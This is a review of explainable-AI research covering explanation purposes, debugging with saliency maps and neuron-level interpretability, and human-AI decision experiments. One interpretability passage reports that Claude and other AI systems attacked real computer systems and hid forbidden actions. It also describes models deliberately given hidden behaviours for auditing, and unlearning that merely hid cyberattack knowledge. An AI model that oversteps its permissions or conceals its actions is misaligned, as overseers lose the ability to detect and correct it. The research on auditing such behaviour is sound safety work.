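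The chain is useful because it separates failures that need different remedies. The method may produce wrong information about the model. The information may be right, but the reader may misunderstand it. Or the reader may understand it but be unable to act on it, like an applicant with no right of appeal. An experiment that measures only the final result cannot distinguish these failures, so Langer and colleagues recommend testing understanding separately, for instance by asking people to predict what the model would decide about a given person or how changing one input would affect its decision.

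They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a purpose. Fairness is *substantially* satisfied if the system is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied if a person can tell whether it is. Explanations mainly help with the epistemic part. A regulator may learn from an explanation that a system breaks an ethical rule, but the system will keep breaking the rule until somebody changes it. For some purposes, the same explanation can help with both parts. A user who understands a recommendation is better able to accept or reject it, so the explanation shows how much autonomy the user has and also increases it.

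In this model, understanding is a means to something else. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) also calls it an intermediary step, although some people value understanding for its own sake.

### One refused loan and four audiences

A worked example makes it easier to see why the purpose matters. Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 10 points:

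score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands of euros) − 3 × (missed payments) + 1 × (years in the current job)

One applicant earns 40,000 euros, has missed one payment and has held the same job for three years. The score is 8 − 3 + 3 = 8, so the lender rejects the application.

A feature attribution requires a reference applicant for comparison. Here, the reference applicant also earns 40,000 euros but has missed no payments and has been in the job for four years, which gives a score of 8 − 0 + 4 = 12, 4 points more than the applicant's. Because the formula only adds and subtracts, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and each attribution is the applicant's points for that input minus the reference applicant's. The attributions are 0 for income, −3 for the missed payment and −1 for time in the job.

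In this attribution, income explains nothing. Yet if the applicant earned 10,000 euros more, the score would be 10 and the lender would approve the loan. Both statements are correct, because the attribution compares the applicant with a chosen reference applicant, while the counterfactual compares the applicant's score with the threshold. The attributions also depend heavily on which reference applicant is chosen. If that person earned 60,000 euros, had no missed payments and had spent four years in the job, the attributions would be −4 for income, −3 for missed payments and −1 for time in the job, and income would look like the main reason for the same refusal.

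The *developer* needs the whole formula more than either of these answers. Points for income have no upper limit, so somebody who earns 200,000 euros gets 40 points, enough for the lender to approve them even with ten missed payments and on their first day in a new job. A developer can see that from the formula, but no explanation of the first applicant's refusal would reveal it. To find out whether 3 points is the right penalty for a missed payment, the developer would also need records of who repaid.

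The *loan officer* has to decide whether to accept the score or ask for a review, and the attribution is a good place to start. It shows that the missed payment is the largest difference from an applicant the lender would approve. The officer can check that entry, and if the bank recorded the payment as missed by mistake, the corrected score is 11 and the applicant passes. The officer may also know something the formula leaves out, for example that the applicant was in hospital that month.

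The same attribution could mislead the *applicant*, who might see the zero beside income and conclude that a better-paid job would not help. An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to know that either 10,000 euros more income or two more years in the job would be enough. But if the applicant has never missed a payment, the entry about the missed payment matters most, because it gives grounds for an appeal. One person can therefore need different explanations for different purposes.

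An *auditor* who wants to know whether the lender discriminates needs different information. The formula does not include the applicant's sex. But suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, all with incomes of 40,000 euros and no missed payments. Each gets 8 points for income and needs two years in the job to pass. If 100 of the men and 300 of the women have been in their jobs for less than two years, perhaps because more of the women recently returned from raising children, the lender refuses three times as many women as men. The lender could correctly tell each refused applicant that they have not been in their job long enough, but none of these explanations would reveal that it refuses more women.

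Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that detecting bias requires a global explanation, while a person who wants reasons for a refused loan needs a local one. Here even the complete formula is not enough to detect bias, because the refusal rates also depend on who applies. The auditor has to count refusals in each group, and then check whether a short time in the job predicts missed repayments. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, also lists the reasons for a decision ("rationale") and its fairness separately among its six kinds of explanation.

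The four audiences differ in what they can change. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, bases a classification on this idea, which comes from a philosophical theory that defines a cause as something one could manipulate to alter an effect. A developer can change the formula, while an applicant can change only some of the inputs. A regulator may be able to change the conditions under which the lender uses the score. Yao concludes that explanations aimed at different changes need different standards of success, and that no one type can replace the others. This seems right for the loan, since a more detailed attribution still would not provide a refusal rate.

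### Justify or question

Three rows of the table contain the word "justify", and some researchers think the field pays too much attention to that purpose. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides work on explanation into two cultures, RED and BLUE. The names come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. RED research serves developers and other experts who want to explore a model, find its bugs and learn from it, mostly during training, so its explanations can be complicated as long as they are faithful and the experts can act on them. BLUE research serves customers and patients who receive a model's decisions. It deals with responsibility, law, trust and ethics, and its explanations are meant to be simple and easy to understand.

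Biecek and Samek argue that researchers neglect RED work. Most of the widely cited surveys they examined from the previous year dealt with trustworthiness and non-technical users. They also complain that reviewers expect every new method to be tested on a broad range of users, which makes it hard to publish a tool that only a specialist could use. They think it is wiser to help developers build better models than to give explanations to the public, because even SHAP and LIME are difficult to understand without technical knowledge. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) had already made a similar distinction between "inside" explanations, which experts use for debugging and validation, and "outside" ones, which society wants as grounds for confidence, but they saw the outside ones as the unmet need.

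Explanations used for justification warrant caution because they can win acceptance without being faithful. A developer looking for faults, by contrast, gains nothing from a comforting but false explanation.

But the division by audience does not quite match the division between questioning and justifying. An applicant who suspects an error is questioning the model as much as an engineer is, and Biecek and Samek allow that an explanation may help a citizen challenge a decision. The word "justify" is also confusing. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks most research in the field treats explanation as a way for interested parties to *assess whether* a decision is justified, which is close to the opposite of persuading them that it is.

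Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, defend justification in a stronger sense. They argue that being justifiable matters more for an algorithm than being transparent, and that pursuing transparency would be a mistake if the aim is decisions that people can challenge. The loan formula gives their view some support, because it is completely transparent but contains no reason for deducting 3 points for a missed payment instead of 1. The lender could justify the penalty with figures on how often people who miss a payment later default, and the applicant could dispute those figures.

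This works only if the reasons a lender gives are the ones it acts on. In Martens and colleagues' example, disputing the "employment stability" cited by the bank would not have helped an applicant, because the model did not use it. A justification is therefore most useful when the person who receives it can question it. Lipton proposed a similar standard for a right to contest decisions, under which an explanation should make clear claims that could be shown to be false, and there should be some way to change the decision if they are. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers should use interpretability as well as accuracy scores to evaluate models, and that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. SHAP scores that vary between runs might not meet the reproducibility requirement.

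### Benefits without tests

Langer and colleagues recorded whether each publication had tested the benefit it claimed for explanations, and most had only asserted it. Trust was the benefit with the most publications. Of these, 67 asserted it without investigating and eleven investigated it. Two of the eleven found evidence of a benefit, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. None of the 35 publications on legal compliance tested it, though courts are better placed than experimenters to decide whether an explanation satisfies a law. For fairness, 31 publications had no test and three had one. Researchers have run more experiments since 2021, but much of the case for the field came from earlier, untested claims.

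*What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) traces such claims to a pattern of reasoning found throughout the literature. An author observes that a model lacks some capability, such as explainability. An explanation method then supplies the capability, which is supposed to bring about a goal, such as trust. Renftle and colleagues object that most authors never define the capability precisely and that the goal does not follow from it. A loan applicant may understand a lender's explanation and remain unconvinced. People can also come to trust a system without any explanation, because it has worked well or because they respect those who recommend it.

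Renftle and colleagues imagine a curious user, Alice, whose spam filter has caught an email that she thinks is genuine. She might ask why the filter classified this message as spam, how it separates spam from normal mail in general, or what actually distinguishes the two. They conclude that current methods can only help with questions that reduce to how the model can be represented as a simple function of inputs that people can interpret. Knowing this is useful for a complicated filter, but it is far from enough to establish trust or fairness. The loan model is already a simple function of meaningful inputs, so even a perfect explanation method would add nothing. The auditor would still have to count refusals, and the applicant would still not know whether the penalty was reasonable.

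People who propose new explanation methods seldom say what purposes the methods serve. Lipton, quoted by Biecek and Samek, complains that papers talk about trust, insight, fairness or causality, and that half of them then produce a set of importance scores with no clear link to any of these. *Goals of Interpretability* makes the same point about missing goals, and concedes that its own textbook had no chapter on the subject until the third edition. Methods are also hard to look up by purpose. Speith reviewed eleven papers that classify explanation methods and found that they sort the methods by how they work, what they produce, or technical distinctions such as local and global.

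A method that serves one purpose may be wrong for another, because different purposes require different qualities. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) reports which properties experts and end users said an explanation needs in different situations. People who want to adjust a system's settings need faithful and stable explanations, or they will change the wrong thing. One participant was willing to accept a less faithful explanation if it was easier to understand. That may be reasonable for someone who wants a rough idea of how a system works, but it would poorly serve an applicant preparing an appeal.

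Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 that an evaluation should match what the researchers claim, and described three levels of test. The most demanding uses real people and the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and compares the system's explanations with ones that people write. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. The least demanding uses no people, only a formal measure that stands in for quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of test most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, though it may also suit early-stage methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A shorter explanation may be easier to read, but its length alone does not show that it will help a doctor diagnose better.

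Biecek and Samek's complaint about user studies fits this scheme. They accept that a method should bring a measurable benefit, and they want researchers to measure it on the people the method is for. Debugging is convenient to test this way because an experimenter can plant a fault in a model and see whether developers find it. Even so, Langer and colleagues list 26 publications that asserted this benefit without investigating it, and three that tested it.

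## Do explanations help developers find and fix faults?

Developers use explanations more than any other audience, at least in the organisations that researchers have asked. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people in roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanations, and they described what they would want explanations for. The others described how organisations had used explanations.

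### Who uses explanations in practice

The data scientists without explanations mostly hoped for help with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, and which inputs they could drop. Several worried about drift, where the data a model receives after release gradually stops resembling its training data. Banks had to audit every model internally, and their data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound.

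In the organisations that already used explanations, machine-learning engineers were the most common readers, followed by specialists such as loan officers. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail, of which five served engineers and none served the people affected by the decisions. Feature attribution was by far the most popular method. Engineers mainly used it before release to see which inputs mattered most and check whether that made sense. Some executives wanted explanations because the company's AI principles called for them, and this could turn into box-ticking. None of the interviewees had deployed global explanations, the kind that Hoffman's participants preferred.

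Firms had several reasons for not showing explanations to customers. The explanations often contradicted what specialists knew about the subject, partly because models pick up patterns with no causal basis. Some took too long to compute. Counterfactuals could describe changes that nobody could make, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many firms had also never decided what they wanted an explanation for. One insurer hoped to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers, using a method that finds the training records that most influenced a prediction. The method was too slow, and it kept returning the same few anomalous drivers instead of similar ones. An engineer can investigate such a result, but it would only confuse a customer.

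Newer studies suggest that not much has changed. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen had wanted to debug a model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. Fifteen had trouble explaining results to end users, and fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also found quality hard to evaluate. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations. Even where software chose articles for each reader, the teams rarely prioritised explanations, because daily operations came first. These studies are too small and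 too different to measure a trend, but none suggests that explanations now mainly reach the public.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped at least moderately. People who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and eight either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know where the fault is.

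### Debugging a model that has learned a shortcut

A common fault is relying on a *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag one hospital prints on its X-rays. Suppose this hospital sees the worst cases, so the tag does predict arthritis in the data.

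1. The engineer tests the model on X-rays held back from training. It scores well, because these X-rays carry the same tags.
2. Something draws the engineer's attention to the tag. It might be a saliency map with a red patch in the corner, or a poor result at another hospital.
3. The engineer pastes the tag onto X-rays that lack it. If the diagnosis changes, the model relies on the tag.
4. The engineer crops the tags out of the training images and trains the model again.
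5. The engineer repeats the pasting test and tries the new model on X-rays from other hospitals, in case it has learned a different shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the result of the pasting test with a *spurious score*. They added the tag to images that lacked it and that the model did not already assign to the class associated with the tag, then measured what share the model moved into that class. If 180 out of 200 images move, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1. The pasting test needs no explanation method, so an explanation is useful mainly for alerting the engineer to the tag.

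### Experiments with planted faults

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can do this by training models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They then tried four ways of making saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. Influence functions, which had not worked for the insurer, rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

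When an image contained the tag, the saliency maps usually highlighted it, both for faulty models and for sound models that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which anything above 0.75 counts as high. For the dog photographs, the faulty models' maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and the sound models' maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore hardly tell whether the model was faulty.

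If the engineer inspects only images without the tag, the map cannot highlight it. Under three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and sound models looked different on such images, but an engineer usually has only one model and no sound copy to compare it with. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

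| What people saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 among those who saw only its predictions. The explanations had some effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so no group without a warning clearly rejected the model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

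*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It offers another way to score different kinds of explanation and argues that some may be effective against unknown shortcuts. This is possible, since the maps of faulty and sound models did differ. But a score that detects a difference between models does not show that a person who has only one model would notice anything wrong.

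Even specialists often fail to notice faults that an explanation displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP charts, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, just as people often fill in missing values with the average. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

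On average the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. This is a poor result, because the researchers asked about each problem and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it. Only four of the eleven noticed the problem with age. Another participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect, said "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Yet when the participants rated how confident they were that they understood the charts, the average was 5.6 out of 7.

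Kaur, Nori and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. People who saw these had less confidence in the model but thought it just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it as ready. One person with a scrambled SHAP chart reasoned that marriage, a college education and being white led to a high income, and found that this made "actual sense". People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which is some reason to prefer a readable model where one is accurate enough.

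Neither exercise included people working without explanations, so neither could show whether the tools were better than nothing. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that included such a group, with 119 machine-learning practitioners in total. Those who had static charts from SHAP or a GAM spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to *satisficing*, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. Interactive tools, which they had expected to make people think harder, took more effort and did not solve the problem. Experience with machine learning did not prevent it either. The more accurate participants tended to be more sceptical and less confident.

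### Raising a suspicion and testing one

A defender of these methods could reply that the experiments expect too much, since explanations may help engineers test for a suspected fault even if they are bad at revealing unsuspected ones. Adebayo and colleagues partly agree, concluding that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut if the engineer already suspects it. To check, the engineer needs to choose images that contain the shortcut and request an explanation for the class associated with it.

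One company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed analyses videos of drivers' faces and had trained separate models to detect smiles and raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the cheek model was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could recognise the mistake because they knew which part of the face ought to matter. They could do this for one video at a time, but they found no meaningful way to combine the heat maps from 100 million frames.

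The reply still overstates the value of saliency maps. An engineer who suspects the hospital tag and then sees it highlighted will probably take this as confirmation, although a sound model may produce much the same map. In the experiment with 200 people, those given a warning and a saliency map rated the faulty model one point below the sound one but did not reject it. TCAV did better and gave fewer false alarms. But once an engineer suspects the tag, pasting it onto other X-rays gives a clearer answer than any of these methods. An explanation is more useful when the direct test is difficult, such as editing a video so that a driver's cheeks rise while the mouth stays still.

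Somebody also has to think of the tag. A radiographer might, if they know which hospitals print tags and which patients those hospitals treat. This may be one reason the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed asked more about a system's data than about its inner workings.

### Features and circuits in large models

A developer whose language model has tried to cover up a forbidden action needs more than a score for each word of the prompt, so interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through its layers. A neuron in one of these layers computes a single number, called its activation, from the list. It then multiplies a fixed pattern by its activation and adds the result back to the list.

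A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to something people can recognise, such as the name John or a mention of the Titanic. A *circuit* is a group of neurons or features that together perform part of the model's computation. To identify a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and guess what they have in common. They test the guess on new text, and switch the feature off to see whether the output changes as expected. To trace a circuit, they work backwards to the neurons that caused an activation and forwards to those that use it.

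In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied such tests to an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy against random text. The descriptions also made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

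Without such tests, researchers can easily fool themselves. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that many methods, including some that intervene on the network, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

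### How readable are single neurons?

For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to study, usually because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). The best-known example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the neurons' activity as a larger set of cleaner features. But this meant they were studying an approximation of the model, which raises the same doubt about faithfulness as LIME does.

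In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find the cat-and-car neuron, an early apparent example of superposition, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to a summary of press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs. A neuron's jobs may look unrelated because the range of inputs it responds to has gradually grown. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how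 one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

Other researchers have found similar evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Even a neuron whose inputs seem unrelated can contribute a single concept. For example, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases.

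Some doubt that this makes whole models much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Both Cammarata and Hilton could be right, because a developer may be able to describe every neuron well and still not know how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

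The number of neurons matters too. Tigges and colleagues, who accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts, could switch off the weakest 92% of the activations they tested while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons in each layer for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

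### From diagnosis to repair

Developers have begun to use these methods to investigate real misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to work mainly towards a complete account of how neural networks function. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within about eighteen months, including investigations of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time and what in its situation influenced it. The model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

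Such an investigation provides a diagnosis, but developers still have to change the model and show that the behaviour has gone. A diagnosis of a real incident is also hard to check, because nobody knows the true cause beforehand. In Part 2 of their study (2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore used models designed to have hidden behaviours. They compared the neurons in each altered model with those in the original, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. A laboratory can make this comparison because it normally keeps earlier versions of its models. The engineer with the X-ray model had no copy without the fault, and an outside examiner may not have one either.

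Finding the relevant neurons may not make the repair simple. Shone and Dunlap report that developers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. They also examined *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. The treated models answered fewer test questions correctly, but with most of the methods they tested, the training appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

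## Do explanations help users decide better with an AI?

A doctor or loan officer who works with an AI model must decide whether to follow each recommendation. If they doubt the model, they usually can't test it, retrain it or compare it with an earlier version, as a developer could. An explanation is supposed to help them tell good recommendations from bad ones, for instance by showing reasons that look wrong when a recommendation is bad.

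Researchers usually test this by giving people a series of cases with known answers. Everyone gets advice from an AI, but only some people also see explanations. The result depends a good deal on what the researchers measure.

### Accuracy, reliance and synergy

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Suppose a user works through 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right on 80. The user overrides the AI on 8 of its 20 errors and on 5 of its 80 correct answers. Because each case has only two possible answers, overriding an error always corrects it, so the user and AI together get 80 + 8 − 5 = 83 cases right.

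Now suppose the AI explains every answer, and the explanations convince the user to accept more of its answers. The user overrides only 3 of the errors and 1 of the correct answers, so the pair gets 80 + 3 − 1 = 82 right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that the user overrides (of 20) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct AI answers that the user overrides (of 80) | 5 | 1 |
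| Cases where the user and the AI agree | 87 | 96 |
| Correct final decisions | 83 | 82 |

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Here the explanations reduced underreliance, which led to four more correct decisions, but increased overreliance, which led to five more wrong ones. Agreement with the AI rose from 87 to 96 cases, so someone who measured only agreement might have called the explanations a success.

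The same change in behaviour would have improved accuracy with a better AI. If the AI were right on 95 cases and the user overrode the same proportions of its errors and correct answers as before, the pair would average about 91.1 right answers without explanations and 94.6 with them, still fewer than the 95 the AI would get alone. An explanation that merely persuades people can therefore raise their accuracy if the AI is reliable enough.

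A pair has *synergy* if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the user in the first example would get 75 cases right without help, scores of 83 and 82 both count as synergy, because they also beat the AI's 80. With the better AI there is no synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it *augmentation* when the pair beats only the unaided person. Augmentation may be good enough where the law requires a human to decide. Otherwise, an organisation that cared only about accuracy would do better to let the AI decide alone.

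### Trust is not reliance

In many studies of people who make decisions with an AI, researchers ask participants how much they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that the answers reveal little about whether people rely on the AI appropriately. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior, and the two don't always match. A loan officer may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with them, but that trust doesn't help with the cases that both get wrong. Another may distrust the system but follow it anyway because every override means extra paperwork.

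Behaviour is also hard to measure. If a user and an AI give the same answer, the user may have followed the advice or may have reached that answer independently. In 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. But ordinary software often shows its advice at once, and people who have already committed to an answer may rely on the advice less than they would at work.

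### An experiment with evenly matched partners

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with several experiments that seemed to show that explanations helped people decide. In all eight studies they tabulated, the AI did better alone than with a person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. As in the example with the better AI, anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores.

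Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them, close to people's accuracy in pilot tests. On the law school questions, the AI scored 65% and people in a pilot scored 67%.

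Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score, and the rest saw explanations as well. For the reviews, most explanations used LIME to highlight the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. One version also highlighted words that favoured the opposite answer, and an adaptive version did so only when the AI's confidence was low. Some participants instead saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. The team found no software that could explain the law school answers adequately, so they adapted explanations from the book and wrote arguments for the wrong options themselves.

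Participants had a financial reason to beat the AI. In the review tasks they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, would not earn a bonus. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could discover how reliable the AI was.

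On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores reached 89%, clearly better than either alone. Those who also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but adding explanations gave no measurable improvement over showing the confidence score.

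The explanations did affect people's answers. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the worked example. These two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because most people found those cases easy, and catching some obvious mistakes may have made them more sceptical of the AI.

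The adaptive version was meant to make people more careful when the AI had low confidence. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. This may be because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so users who simply became warier would have rejected good advice along with bad. To benefit, they had to work out which seven recommendations were wrong, and the highlights did not help them enough with that.

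With the adaptive version for beer reviews, 53% of participants found the hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38% for the software's highlights, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers also analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Only 17 said they had used the explanations for their intended purpose, checking the AI's reasoning. Another 29 said they had used the highlights to read faster. Faster reading may help a busy user, but the experiment was not designed to measure speed.

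The study is a good test of whether explanations help a person and an AI of similar accuracy do better together than either does alone, but its tasks were easy to learn and carried little risk. A doctor might benefit more from an explanation than a crowd worker reading beer reviews, and Bansal and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to medicine.

### The pooled evidence

A single experiment could be unusual, so researchers combine the results of many in a meta-analysis. Because experiments score performance differently, researchers first convert each result into an *effect size*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. If people with explanations average 82, people without them average 80, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.2.

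By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. The figure is 54% for an effect of 0.1 and 50% for no effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (augmentation, with an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (no synergy, with an effect size of −0.23).

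Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone, whether or not the AI gave explanations. The effect size was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and the difference was not significant. This evidence is indirect because the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on who does which part of a task.

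The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (an effect of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect of −0.54). One team had used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

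Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust themselves. The AI's accuracy may also matter, because a more accurate AI leaves its user fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override.

A person and an AI can also do better together than either would alone, even if the person never has to judge the AI's advice. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and in one of those the person did better alone.

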